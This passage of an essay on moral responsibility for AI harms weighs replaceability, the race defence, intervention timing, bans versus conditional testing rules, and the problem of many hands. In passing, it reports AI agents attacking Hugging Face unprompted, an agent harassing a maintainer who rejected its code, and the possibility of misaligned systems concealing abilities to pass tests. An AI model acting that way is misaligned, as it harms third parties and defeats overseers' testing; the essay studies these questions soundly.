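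Glover thought that an action with a tiny effect can still do harm. In his example, 100 villagers each have a plate of 100 beans, and 100 bandits each take one bean from every plate. No villager would notice one missing bean, but together the bandits eat all the lunches, and each bandit has taken 100 beans, or one lunch. By the same reasoning, if 1,000 employees contributed equally to F's model, each employee's share of the $100 million expected loss would be $100,000. But if an equally able applicant would have taken an employee's job, Glover's view implies that taking it made no difference and so wasn't wrong. Williams could still say that the work is the employee's own, whoever else was willing to do it.

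Someone who takes such a job to make the work safer also has to stay worried. Two of the advisers doubted that people do. One had noticed that employees of these companies tend to come to believe that alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) will be fairly easy, and suspected that motivated reasoning and social pressure were the cause. The other advised new recruits to keep friends who worry about AI. If they are right, George may become as keen on the weapons as the man he displaced.

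A public resignation may make a difference that a quiet refusal to apply would not, even if somebody else fills the post the next day. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 because he thought there was a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes safety concerns as having gone mainstream after the researcher's resignation.

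The case for taking the job seems strongest for a junior engineer who would be easy to replace and would learn something useful for safety. It is weakest for a researcher who could find a way to halve the cost of training models, because the company would struggle to replace her and every rival could use the method if she published it.

### Can a company plead the race?

A developer that holds back may lose influence to its competitors as well as profits. Anthropic made this argument when it changed its safety policy. In earlier versions, it had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that the overall risk depends on what all developers do. If one paused while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that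 paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a significant lead over every competitor in building a highly capable model and can't yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The second is when all the competitors with such models can make that argument and Anthropic's protections are weaker than theirs. Neither commitment applies to a close race against a careless competitor, which is probably the most dangerous situation.

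The broken promise matters as well as the risk. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one critic recalls Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the old policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses. Such a commitment is meant to stop you from changing your mind under pressure, and competition was surely the most predictable pressure in 2023. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some observers now consider every AI company's safety promises worthless. If so, this is one of Glover's spirals, in which each withdrawn promise makes it less reasonable for anyone else to keep theirs.

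By September, Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI expressed support.

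President Trump rejected an AI slowdown. He told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" and worried about losing America's lead over China (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). But his former AI adviser David Sacks wrote that companies were free to slow down if they found their unreleased models frightening, and should "stop pretending" that they needed anyone's permission (The Straits Times, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

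Sacks was right that companies have this power, and Anthropic soon used some of it. In November it announced that it had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, although Amodei recommended a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged the competitive costs of slowing down. Investors didn't seem alarmed, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. But the shares had fallen below their initial price the week before, and a one-day rise is weak evidence of what the delay will cost.

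It is less clear that one company can achieve much by itself. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) suspects that this is a slight underestimate. He predicts a larger effect if Anthropic keeps up the 14-day wait, which would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. These figures come from a speculative model, but they suggest that competition gives a company a fair defence for not pausing alone for years. Competition doesn't excuse skipping a week of safety tests, as F did in the earlier example.

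Some of the companies that cite the race as an excuse also helped to start it. English criminal law limits a similar excuse. A person who commits a crime under threat of death can often plead duress, but not if he chose to join a violent gang and should have foreseen that its members might threaten him. In 1987 the Court of Appeal rejected the plea of a man who had joined a gang of armed robbers and said that one of them had threatened to shoot him if he backed out. F's founders didn't join a criminal gang, and they may have had good reasons to enter the market, but the only threat they faced was the loss of business and influence.

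But the rule is about excuses, so a company that helped to create a race may still be right to stay in it. A man who carelessly starts a fire should break into his neighbour's shed to fetch the hose, but he is still to blame for the fire and should pay for the door. Similarly, F might be right to build its second model because a reckless rival is close behind, but still be to blame for provoking that rival with its first. Like the woman who poisoned the teapot, F would also have a stronger duty than a newcomer to put things right, in this case by helping to end the race.

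One test of whether a company sincerely believes this defence is whether it would accept a rule that also bound its competitors. Amodei has proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators embedded in each company and limits on the pace of development, which counts in Anthropic's favour. Once competitors agree to slow down, the defence counts against anyone who refuses to join them. Glover observed that a person who stops helping to push a car makes everyone else push harder, and a developer that refuses to slow down likewise makes restraint harder for the others.

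The defence is weaker for governments than for companies. S can restrict all its own developers at once, so it can't use competition between them as an excuse, only competition from abroad. Mint's *Trump's AI game plan* reports Trump as saying that the United States is "leading by a lot". But a bigger lead gives the country more time to spend on safety without losing that lead.

Amodei shares the president's fear of falling behind, and calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. So even he accepts the race defence as a last resort. He and Amodei mainly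 disagree about whether an agreement is possible and how many years of slowdown safety requires. The first signs were discouraging. According to Alberto, the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development. But until a state has made a serious offer, it can't be confident that the other side would refuse.

### Benefits to many, risks to others

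The benefits of AI could be enormous. Amodei thinks it could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If he is right, refusing to build AI would also leave people to die of diseases it could have cured, though on most accounts this would be allowing deaths rather than causing them.

Suppose F's model is worth $1 billion to the 50 million people of S, or $20 each. Their expected loss from the attack is only $2 each, so the model easily passes a cost-benefit test. But F weakens this defence if it also argues that a rival would probably have built a similar model, because people would then probably have had most of the benefits anyway. Suppose either model alone would provide the full $1 billion and a second would add nothing. If F doesn't displace the rival, it adds benefits only in the one case in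 ten where the rival wouldn't have built. The expected gain is then $100 million, which only just covers the expected harm from F's model, not counting whatever people gain by having the benefits sooner.

Even a large surplus may not justify the risk if the people who bear it don't share the benefits. If everyone gains $20 and risks $2, no one seems to have grounds to complain in advance. If a million customers and shareholders take the whole $1 billion, the other 49 million people bear the risk for nothing. Following Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks in 1939, economists sometimes call a change an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. This seems a weak justification to give the losers, since they don't benefit from money that F could pay them but doesn't.

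F could send each of the 49 million a cheque for $2, or $98 million in total. That would cover their expected loss, but if the attack happened, 10,000 people would still lose $2 million each. F couldn't compensate them in full from its own assets, because the total is four times what it has, so its offer to pay for any damage depends on its insurance. No payment could compensate anyone the attack killed.

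Philosophers who think we must be able to justify our conduct to each person affected disagree about when to compare gains and losses. Johann Frick compares people's prospects before anyone takes the risk. On his approach, a risk of $2 for a gain of $20 is acceptable. Sophia Reibetanz argued that if we know somebody will suffer a loss, we should give that person's complaint its full weight, even though we can't yet name them. F can reply that there will most likely be no victims. But if we multiply each victim's $2 million loss by the 1 in 200 chance of the attack, the complaint is still worth $10,000, which is 500 times what any single person gains. However, counting complaints this way seems to forbid much of ordinary life, including air travel, since planes occasionally fall on people who aren't flying. Frick's approach seems more plausible for risks of this size, provided that the people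 at risk share in the gains.

Citizens who benefit still haven't agreed to the risk. If a stranger puts $20 in my pocket and then enters my savings in a lottery, I can object even if the odds were in my favour. Doctors need a patient's consent before a drug trial for the same reason. But a drug trial can go ahead without the people who decline, while F would need all 50 million citizens to agree, and a single refusal would stop it. The same rule would prevent anyone from building a power station. When the public can't avoid sharing a risk, a fair collective decision is probably the closest we can get to consent.

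Developers now largely make that decision themselves. Anthropic publishes risk reports explaining whether it believes its models' benefits justify their risks, and it plans to have outsiders review the reports. This is more than the law generally requires, but the company is still judging its own conduct. Amodei himself writes that "society must have a say" in how people use the technology. Lifland agrees with him that governments should have the power to block dangerous models. He thinks this would be better, despite many problems, than trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own activities.

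If S's legislature debated F's training run and voted to allow it, citizens who opposed it would have a weaker complaint against F, just as people who opposed a motorway have a weaker complaint about its traffic if it was approved by a vote. The vote wouldn't bind foreigners, who had no part in it but may be victims of the same attack. It also couldn't excuse F if F had misled the legislature about the danger.

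Approval also has to cover the actual risk. A leader can accept a risk on citizens' behalf for the sake of the benefits, but only if he believes the risk is real. As an elected president, Trump could claim to speak for the voters in refusing to slow AI down. But he has called the warnings "a hoax" and said that robots taking over the world is "not going to happen", so he hasn't accepted the risk on anyone's behalf.

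## How does the timing of intervention change responsibility?

Early in the 20th century, a British Royal Commission on the motor car thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. David Collingridge used this example in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) to illustrate what people now call Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is new, a government can steer it easily but can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

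Blame requires both knowledge and control, so Collingridge's dilemma seems to give state S an excuse at every stage. Before training, S didn't know what the model would be able to do, and after the attack, S knew but could no longer prevent the harm. If both excuses work, a government could permit any new technology and never be to blame for the results. Collingridge doubted that better forecasts would help much, and recommended choosing technologies and policies that are easy to correct after a mistake. His advice suggests that S could still be to blame for failing to keep its decision reversible, since a government that can't foresee a harm can often foresee that it may want to change its mind.

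### Four chances to stop

Suppose the original 1 in 200 risk in the invented case has two parts: a 1 in 20 chance that F's model turns out to be good at hacking and, if it does, a 1 in 10 chance that a criminal gets hold of it and carries out the attack. Suppose also that training costs F $100 million, and that the model is worth $1 billion to the people of S, as before.

Before training, nobody can know which sort of model F will get. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that a model's measured performance, such as how well it predicts text, improves continuously, whereas practical abilities may emerge abruptly. But S, C and P can all still prevent the harm by refusing permission, chips or data-centre space. Stopping at this point wastes no training, but it costs the public the whole $1 billion, and in 19 cases out of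 20 the model would have been no use to a hacker.

During internal deployment, F can test the finished model. If the model is good at hacking, the chance of the attack rises from 1 in 200 to 1 in 10, and the expected loss from $100 million to $2 billion. If it isn't, both fall to zero. F can lock up a dangerous model, which wastes the $100 million spent on training and forgoes the $1 billion of benefits, but only one model in 20 is dangerous. S can also forbid the release, but only if somebody tells it the test results.

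After a restricted release, F also learns from what its customers do with the model, and so do researchers and victims. F can still withdraw the model, although by then hospitals and businesses may rely on it. F can also lose this control suddenly if the model leaks. Bernardi and colleagues recall that Meta's Llama leaked online a week after Meta made it available to researchers on request.

After an open-weight release, anyone can test the model, so the public may soon know more about its dangers than F ever did. (After a theft, perhaps only the thief learns more.) But nobody can stop the copies. Even if S searched every computer in the country, which would be intolerable, it would miss the copies abroad. People can only repair vulnerable software, catch criminals and help victims, and most of those who pay for this never dealt with F.

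Knowledge and control therefore overlap most during internal deployment, so failing to act then is hardest to excuse. But usually only F has the knowledge at that stage. S can use its power only if it has already required F to report its findings, so how far S can be excused for not acting depends on what it did before it had that knowledge.

### Blame for an earlier choice

If someone lacked knowledge or control when the harm happened, we look for an earlier choice that led to that. Philosophers call this way of assigning blame "tracing." A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he hits someone, but he could control how much he drank, and he knew he would be driving home.

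Holly Smith's "benighting acts" apply the same idea to ignorance. In her 1983 example, a doctor who hasn't kept up with his medical journals gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He was trying to help and believed the dose was right. Smith asked what he is to blame for. If it is only for neglecting the journals, he is no worse than a colleague who also neglected them but never treated a premature baby. If it is for the injury, we are blaming him for something he did in good faith.

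If F publishes an untested model and then discovers that it is dangerous, F can't excuse itself by saying it can no longer do anything, because it chose to publish when it could have waited. S would be in a similar position if it had closed the office that was going to test the model. The law may even discourage companies from looking for dangers, if looking makes them more likely to have to pay for the harm.

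In 2005, Manuel Vargas pointed out a difficulty with tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice. In his example, a teenager named Jeff deliberately makes himself into a jerk because he thinks it will impress girls. Years later, as a manager, he lays off his staff cruelly without noticing that he is doing anything wrong. His cruelty traces back to a free choice, but a schoolboy could hardly have foreseen the layoffs. An official who voted in 2010 against paying for an AI regulator seems to be in Jeff's position. An official who closes the testing office in 2026 is more like a drunk driver. She can be responsible without foreseeing the particular attack, as long as she can foresee that the state will be unable to detect a danger that experts have described to it.

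Tracing is in one respect easier with institutions than with people. The minister who closed the office may have retired by the time of the attack, and her successor did nothing wrong by inheriting the problem, though he should fix it as soon as he learns of it. But S remains the same state, so it can be to blame for what it did under either minister.

### Luck and hindsight

Suppose 200 firms each publish the same kind of untested model, and a criminal uses one in a $20 billion attack. The firms all behaved the same way, but nearly everyone will blame only the firm whose model the criminal used. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made this problem, known as moral luck, famous in 1976. Nagel imagined a lorry driver who hasn't had his brakes checked. The driver will blame himself far more if a child runs into the road than if none does, although he had no control over where the child was.

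Michael Zimmerman argues that the lucky and unlucky drivers are equally blameworthy, but the unlucky one is to blame for more things. This seems right, and it means that critics needn't wait for a victim before condemning the other 199 firms. Compensation is a separate question. Charging every firm its expected loss of $100 million would raise the $20 billion that the victims need, whereas the unlucky firm, if it resembles F, has only $5 billion.

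Knowing how things turned out also distorts people's judgement of what was foreseeable. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas, told some of them one of several possible endings, and asked everyone how likely each ending had been. People who were told an ending rated it as more likely than people who were told none. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski found a similar effect in 1995. Three-quarters of the people they asked to judge without knowing the outcome thought a flood was too unlikely to justify a city's spending money on precautions. Most people who were told that the flood had happened judged the decision not to spend the money negligent.

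After the attack, S and F will therefore look more careless than they were. The law offers defendants some protection, such as time limits on claims and, in some places, a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time. Moral critics have no such rules, but they can at least check which warnings each party had received and when.

### The warnings from 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked developers in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories thought that developers were racing to build systems they couldn't understand or reliably control. After the letter, developers knew that many researchers considered them reckless, though it included little detail about how the harm would happen. Two months later the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence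 statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, so those three companies can't say they had never considered the possibility of great harm.

Governments made a similar admission in November 2023, when 28 countries and the European Union accepted in the Bletchley Declaration that frontier AI might cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern. In May 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues warned governments that they needed the capacity to halt dangerous development. In January 2025, nearly 100 experts, backed by 30 countries, published the first *International AI Safety Report*, which covered AI-assisted cyberattacks and the fact that published weights cannot be recalled. A government that permitted a training run after the report came out had good reason to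 foresee the kind of attack in the invented case, though not its date or the model involved.

Many officials don't seem to have absorbed the warnings. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that policymakers in Washington often think AI companies have their systems under control, while people at the companies expect regulation to fix the problem. In June 2025 an adviser said that most of Congress didn't seem to believe the companies' announcements that they were working on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Disbelief is a weak excuse for someone who never checked, and each side could easily have checked whether the other was dealing with the danger.

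In 2026 the warnings became much more specific. In January, Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* went through the dangers of misaligned AI, misuse, concentrated power and lost jobs one by one. In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In September Amodei warned about swarms of such agents, giving a mechanism, a rough date and a cost at least ten times the loss in the invented case. Newspapers around the world reported his warning.

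If F trained its model in 2022, S has a fairly good excuse for doing nothing. If F trained it in 2024, S should have expected trouble of this general kind, and by late 2026 S would have needed a strong reason not to act. The warnings count for less against C and P. A chip maker that read all of them would have learned that frontier AI is dangerous, but not whether F was careful.

A warning about a 1 in 200 risk isn't refuted when the event fails to happen, so a sceptic can't dismiss the first warnings just because developers ignored the request for a six-month pause and no catastrophe followed in those six months. Experts also disagreed throughout, but disagreement among experts is usually a reason to investigate, especially if investigating takes few resources.

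### How long a head start lasts

A government that learns of a dangerous ability from one developer has limited time before others have it too. Pilz and colleagues attribute this to falling chip prices and improving algorithms, which let developers get more performance for the same money. Over time, more people can afford any given level of performance (the "access effect"), while those who keep spending the same amount get better models than before (the "performance effect"). The biggest spenders therefore tend to discover dangerous abilities first, and smaller developers follow.

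The cost of training a model to a given level of performance can fall very fast. Pilz and colleagues report that training a model to recognise images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 in 2021. The price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computation needed for image recognition every nine months. If both trends applied to F's model, a training run that cost $100 million would cost about $8 million two years later, when the attack takes place. Frontier models may not follow the trend for image recognition, but the cost of matching a given model almost certainly falls over time. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, and Bernardi and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that 29 organisations had since trained models with more compute.

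Criminals don't need to train a model if somebody publishes the weights of an equally good one. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index of capabilities. Its earlier estimate was three months. *How far behind are open models?* gives a longer estimate, based on how long open models took to match scores first reached by closed models on 17 benchmarks. The lag was 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train on. The private figure may be more accurate, though faulty hosting of the open models and OpenAI's access to most of the problems in one private benchmark could each have inflated it.

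We can use these figures to estimate how long S has to prepare. Suppose F discovers the hacking ability two months before it releases the model and tells S at once. If the lag is four months, S has six months until anyone can download something as good, and if the lag is nine months, it has eleven. If S needs a year to pass a law, it will be six months late in the first case and one month late in the second. Both lags describe gaps that open models have already closed, so they aren't forecasts, and hacking ability may spread faster or slower than average. But it seems sensible to plan for the shorter lag, because S loses little by being ready too early.

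F can still do a good deal in six months, such as letting defenders use the model first so that they can find and fix weaknesses before criminals can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues recommend using leading models this way, but warn that in fields such as biotechnology an attacker may have the advantage even over a defender with a better model. They think governments should watch for abilities that favor attackers and prepare to restrict their spread.

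The short lag also affects what S is to blame for. Open-weight models would have matched F's model for about 20 of the 24 months between F's training run and the attack. If S had stopped only F, the criminal could probably have used another model. S's more serious failure may therefore be that it didn't prepare for an ability that was going to spread anyway.

### The case against acting early

A ban on F's training run would prevent the attack in one case out of 200 but deprive people of the model in all of them. It would save an expected $100 million and cost $1 billion. A precaution can be worthwhile even if it is nearly always unnecessary. People wear seat belts on thousands of journeys in which they don't crash, because wearing one takes almost no effort. But the ban is expensive, and its price would be worth paying only if the possible harm were large enough. At these odds, the attack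 would have to cost more than $200 billion, a figure within the range that Amodei fears.

An early ban may also make later ones harder. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists many ways a pause could backfire. The first is that it comes too soon, and people conclude it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help. Work could also move to less scrupulous developers or into the military, or chips could get cheaper and algorithms better during the pause, producing a dangerous leap when it ends.

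One reason for S to act early is that it can repeal a ban, whereas F can't take back weights it has published. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when useful information is on its way, even someone who is neutral about risk has an extra reason to put off an irreversible option. If F will know in three months whether its model can hack, it has a strong reason not to publish the weights today. The argument is weaker against training, because F can delete a model that it has kept to itself. Delay can also do irreversible harm, since people may die waiting for a cure, and Bostrom worries that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban.

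### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

Bostrom writes mainly about the harm of delaying superintelligence. He thinks building it is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness than like Russian roulette, the comparison some critics make, because 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die. At that rate, about 31 million people would die during a six-month delay, though nobody knows how many of those deaths AI could prevent.

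His simplest model considers only people alive now, who have an average of 40 years left to live. He assumes successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If the only options are to launch now or never, launching raises average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

Usually we can also wait while safety improves, which lowers the risk of catastrophe, but more people die of other causes in the meantime. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the continuous rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom's formula implies that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r). If the risk starts at 20%, the results are as follows.

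| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2 years 7 months |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1 year 3 months |

The wait is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. If safety barely improves, waiting achieves little, and if it improves quickly, the wait is short.

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic by assuming that safety improves fastest just after the system is built, because researchers can study the system itself. In that case, it may be best to follow what he calls a "swift to harbor, slow to berth" approach, developing the system quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it.

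The results depend heavily on the assumed gain in lifespan. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk in the simplest model drops from 97% to 33%. Because that model uses averages, a policy would pass its test even if it killed 97 of every 100 people at once and gave the other three 1,400 years each. Those three would live 4,200 years in total, more than the 4,000 that all 100 would otherwise have left. Bostrom's later models give less weight to the later years of very long lives, and the waits they support are somewhat longer.

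In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations. Many people care about them, and extinction would prevent them from existing. Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000, and he wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent first. Bostrom admits he has left future generations for later work, and says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself. Häggström fears that policymakers will use it as a guide anyway.

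Bostrom's figures concern extinction, so we can't use them to decide what to do about a $20 billion attack. His point about when safety improves fastest does apply to F, and it makes S easier to excuse for permitting the training run but makes S's later decisions matter more. "Slow to berth" is good advice only for a government that can still delay release after training, so a government that let F train without securing any power over the release has followed only half of Bostrom's advice.

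### Can safety work make things worse?

A stranger objection to early precautions is that they may postpone a failure until it is much larger. *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, illustrates this with a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks you for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't stop her from falling, but it will help her climb high enough that the fall may kill her, so you shouldn't give it to her. They argue that AI may be similar. If a serious failure is certain, if failures get worse as AI becomes more powerful, and if safety work means that AI is more powerful when it first fails, then safety work makes things worse. They present this as a puzzle, because apparently sound reasoning leads to an implausible conclusion.

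Suppose that without safeguards F's systems would fail next year and do $2 billion of damage, while with safeguards they would fail a year later and do $20 billion. The safeguards might instead prevent the failure altogether, but they would need a better than 90% chance of doing so to reduce the expected damage. If the later failure would do only $3 billion of damage, a chance of just over one in three would be enough. Cappelen and colleagues expect the damage to grow faster than safety can improve. Every safeguard relies on fallible people, and preventing all harm takes great precision that causing harm does not require.

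Considering only the first failure is also a mistake. Cappelen and colleagues themselves give the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, when you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack bigger, since the town becomes the first target, but you should obviously do it. Similarly, if F's $20 billion failure is coming anyway, leaving out the safeguards means that people suffer both failures and lose $22 billion. Cappelen and colleagues reply that we can't be sure the later disasters would happen regardless, and that an early one might lead people to take more care.

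Much depends on whether early failures stop AI development. The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence. It helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown, but Anthropic's later delay was short. Allowing an early failure achieves little if development only pauses and then resumes. A worse accident might have had more effect, but its severity would also be a reason to prevent it. Cappelen and colleagues define an AI failure as an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people, although they think other definitions would work too.

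They are less opposed to measures that reduce the damage. They accept that fixing handles to the rock could be a great idea, since the climber could grab them as she fell, even though the handles would also help her get higher. Repairing the software that a hacker would attack seems to be a precaution of this kind.

Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that it might be better to let AI accidents happen and use them to win support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, reply that it is doubtful whether anyone may expose people to serious harm for a distant goal that may be neither achieved nor necessary. The plan may also fail, because companies can dismiss a small accident as a fixable glitch, a very large one may come too late, and a deceptive AI system might behave well until it is too powerful to stop. Sterri and Skjelbred would rather use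 workers' anger about lost jobs to build support for a ban, though they concede that this too is ethically dubious. If S let an accident happen as a warning to others, S would be harder to excuse than a state that was merely slow to act, because S would have wanted the accident.

### A ban or a conditional rule?

Besides banning the training run or ignoring it, S could let F train on condition that F tests the model and keeps it locked up if it can hack. The table compares this rule with a ban, excluding F's spending on training and testing and assuming nobody steals the model before F tests it.

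| Rule | Expected loss avoided | Expected benefits forgone | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on training | $100 million | $1 billion | −$900 million |
| Conditional rule, perfect test | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Test misses 1 in 5 dangerous models | $80 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| Test also fails 1 in 10 safe models | $80 million | $135 million | −$55 million |

Even with a test that misses some dangerous models, the conditional rule does far better than the ban. But false alarms greatly reduce its benefit, because far more models are safe than dangerous. With the test in the last row, the rule is worse than doing nothing, though still much better than the ban.

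A ban becomes more attractive as the stakes rise. If the test misses one dangerous model in five and gives no false alarms, a ban is the better rule only when the attack would cost more than $960 billion. This may explain much of the disagreement between people who fear expensive crimes and people, such as Yudkowsky and Soares, who fear extinction. The choice also depends on whether the tests can work at all. Häggström cites growing evidence that AI systems are becoming aware of their own situation, which might allow a misaligned system to conceal its abilities. If the most dangerous models were also the best at passing tests, a conditional rule would fail to stop the models S most needed to stop.

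Bostrom thinks a rule that permits deployment once a developer has met safety standards might in theory be better than a ban, but that lawmakers would struggle to write sensible criteria precisely enough. His own models support a conditional rule, since the best policy in them is to launch quickly if the tests go well and to wait if they don't. He adds that tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results. Anthropic's abandoned safety pledge was also a conditional rule, but the company could drop it on its own. S could repeal a law too, but only in public, and F couldn't repeal it alone.

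A conditional rule also deals with S's original excuse. S can pass one without knowing whether a particular model will be dangerous. The rule is already in force when the test results arrive, so S doesn't have to legislate during the few months before the ability spreads. S may have had good reasons not to ban F's training run, but few of them also explain why it never asked F to test the model.

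## How is moral responsibility divided among many contributors?

After the attack, firm F could say that it would have had no model without chip maker C's chips. C and data-centre company P could say that F decided what to do with their products, and state S could blame all three companies. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. He argued that so many government officials contribute to a policy, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for it. For example, a minister might say that she signed what her staff gave her, while her staff might say that they only gave advice.

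Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computers in 1996. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987, several of whom died. The software contained errors, but the manufacturer had also tested it badly, left out the hardware safety locks that earlier models had, and responded slowly to complaints.

*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) explains that the problem of many hands is one of four barriers to accountability that Nissenbaum identified. The other three are dismissing harmful errors as bugs, blaming a convenient scapegoat, and profiting from a system while disclaiming liability for it. F could raise all four barriers by calling the theft of its weights a glitch, firing one engineer, citing a liability disclaimer in its terms of use, and pointing out that hundreds of other people had worked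 on the model.

Sometimes responsibility is hard to divide only because outsiders can't tell who did what, and an inquiry with access to internal emails could solve that. Dividing it is harder if the inquiry finds that 50 people were each slightly careless. Each deserves a little criticism, but no individual's fault seems proportionate to a $20 billion loss.

### Can a learning machine leave nobody responsible?

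Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that when a machine learns, there may be nobody who meets the conditions for responsibility, however few people were involved. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can predict and control what it does. But a learning machine's behaviour depends partly on what it has learned in use, so the maker can't predict it, and the operator may be unable to inspect or correct what it has learned. One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office building and one day leaves an executive waiting so long that he misses an important meeting. Matthias concluded that we must either give up such machines or accept a "responsibility gap", in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for the harm these machines do.

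If a criminal used F's model, there is no complete responsibility gap, because the criminal is to blame. The argument matters more if the model launched the attack by itself, but F knew before releasing the model that it couldn't fully predict what the model would do. Someone who lets a tiger loose in a park can't predict whom it will bite, but that hardly excuses them. A gap seems possible only if everyone took reasonable care and the model did something that nobody had reason to fear. After the incidents of 2026, a developer would find it difficult to claim that nobody had reason to fear hacking.

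Nguyen and colleagues go further than Matthias by arguing that some arrangements of people, machines and institutions make accountability impossible until the arrangement changes. They used published research and interviews with 27 AI professionals to draw up 20 questions for detecting the conditions that make accountability impossible. When they applied the questions to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, they found 17 of the 20 conditions. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent attacked the maintainer of a software project online after he rejected its code. The agent had been given a human identity, and nobody could identify the person operating it.

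But Nguyen and colleagues are writing about accountability, which requires somebody to explain their conduct to people who can question them and impose consequences. A hit-and-run driver the police never find isn't accountable to anyone, but he is still to blame. The same is true of the agent's unknown operator, if he was reckless. S could also change the arrangement, for instance by requiring people to register the agents they run. Nguyen and colleagues note that some organisations benefit from a lack of accountability, so we shouldn't expect those organisations to propose such a rule.

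### Too many people to ask

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that the problem AI creates is an abundance of responsibility, not a shortage. By "responsible" he means answerable. If you are answerable for a harm, other people can reasonably ask you to explain and justify what you did, and those you harmed may be entitled to a reply. On his view, you are answerable if you caused or contributed to the harm and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type, even if you did nothing wrong.

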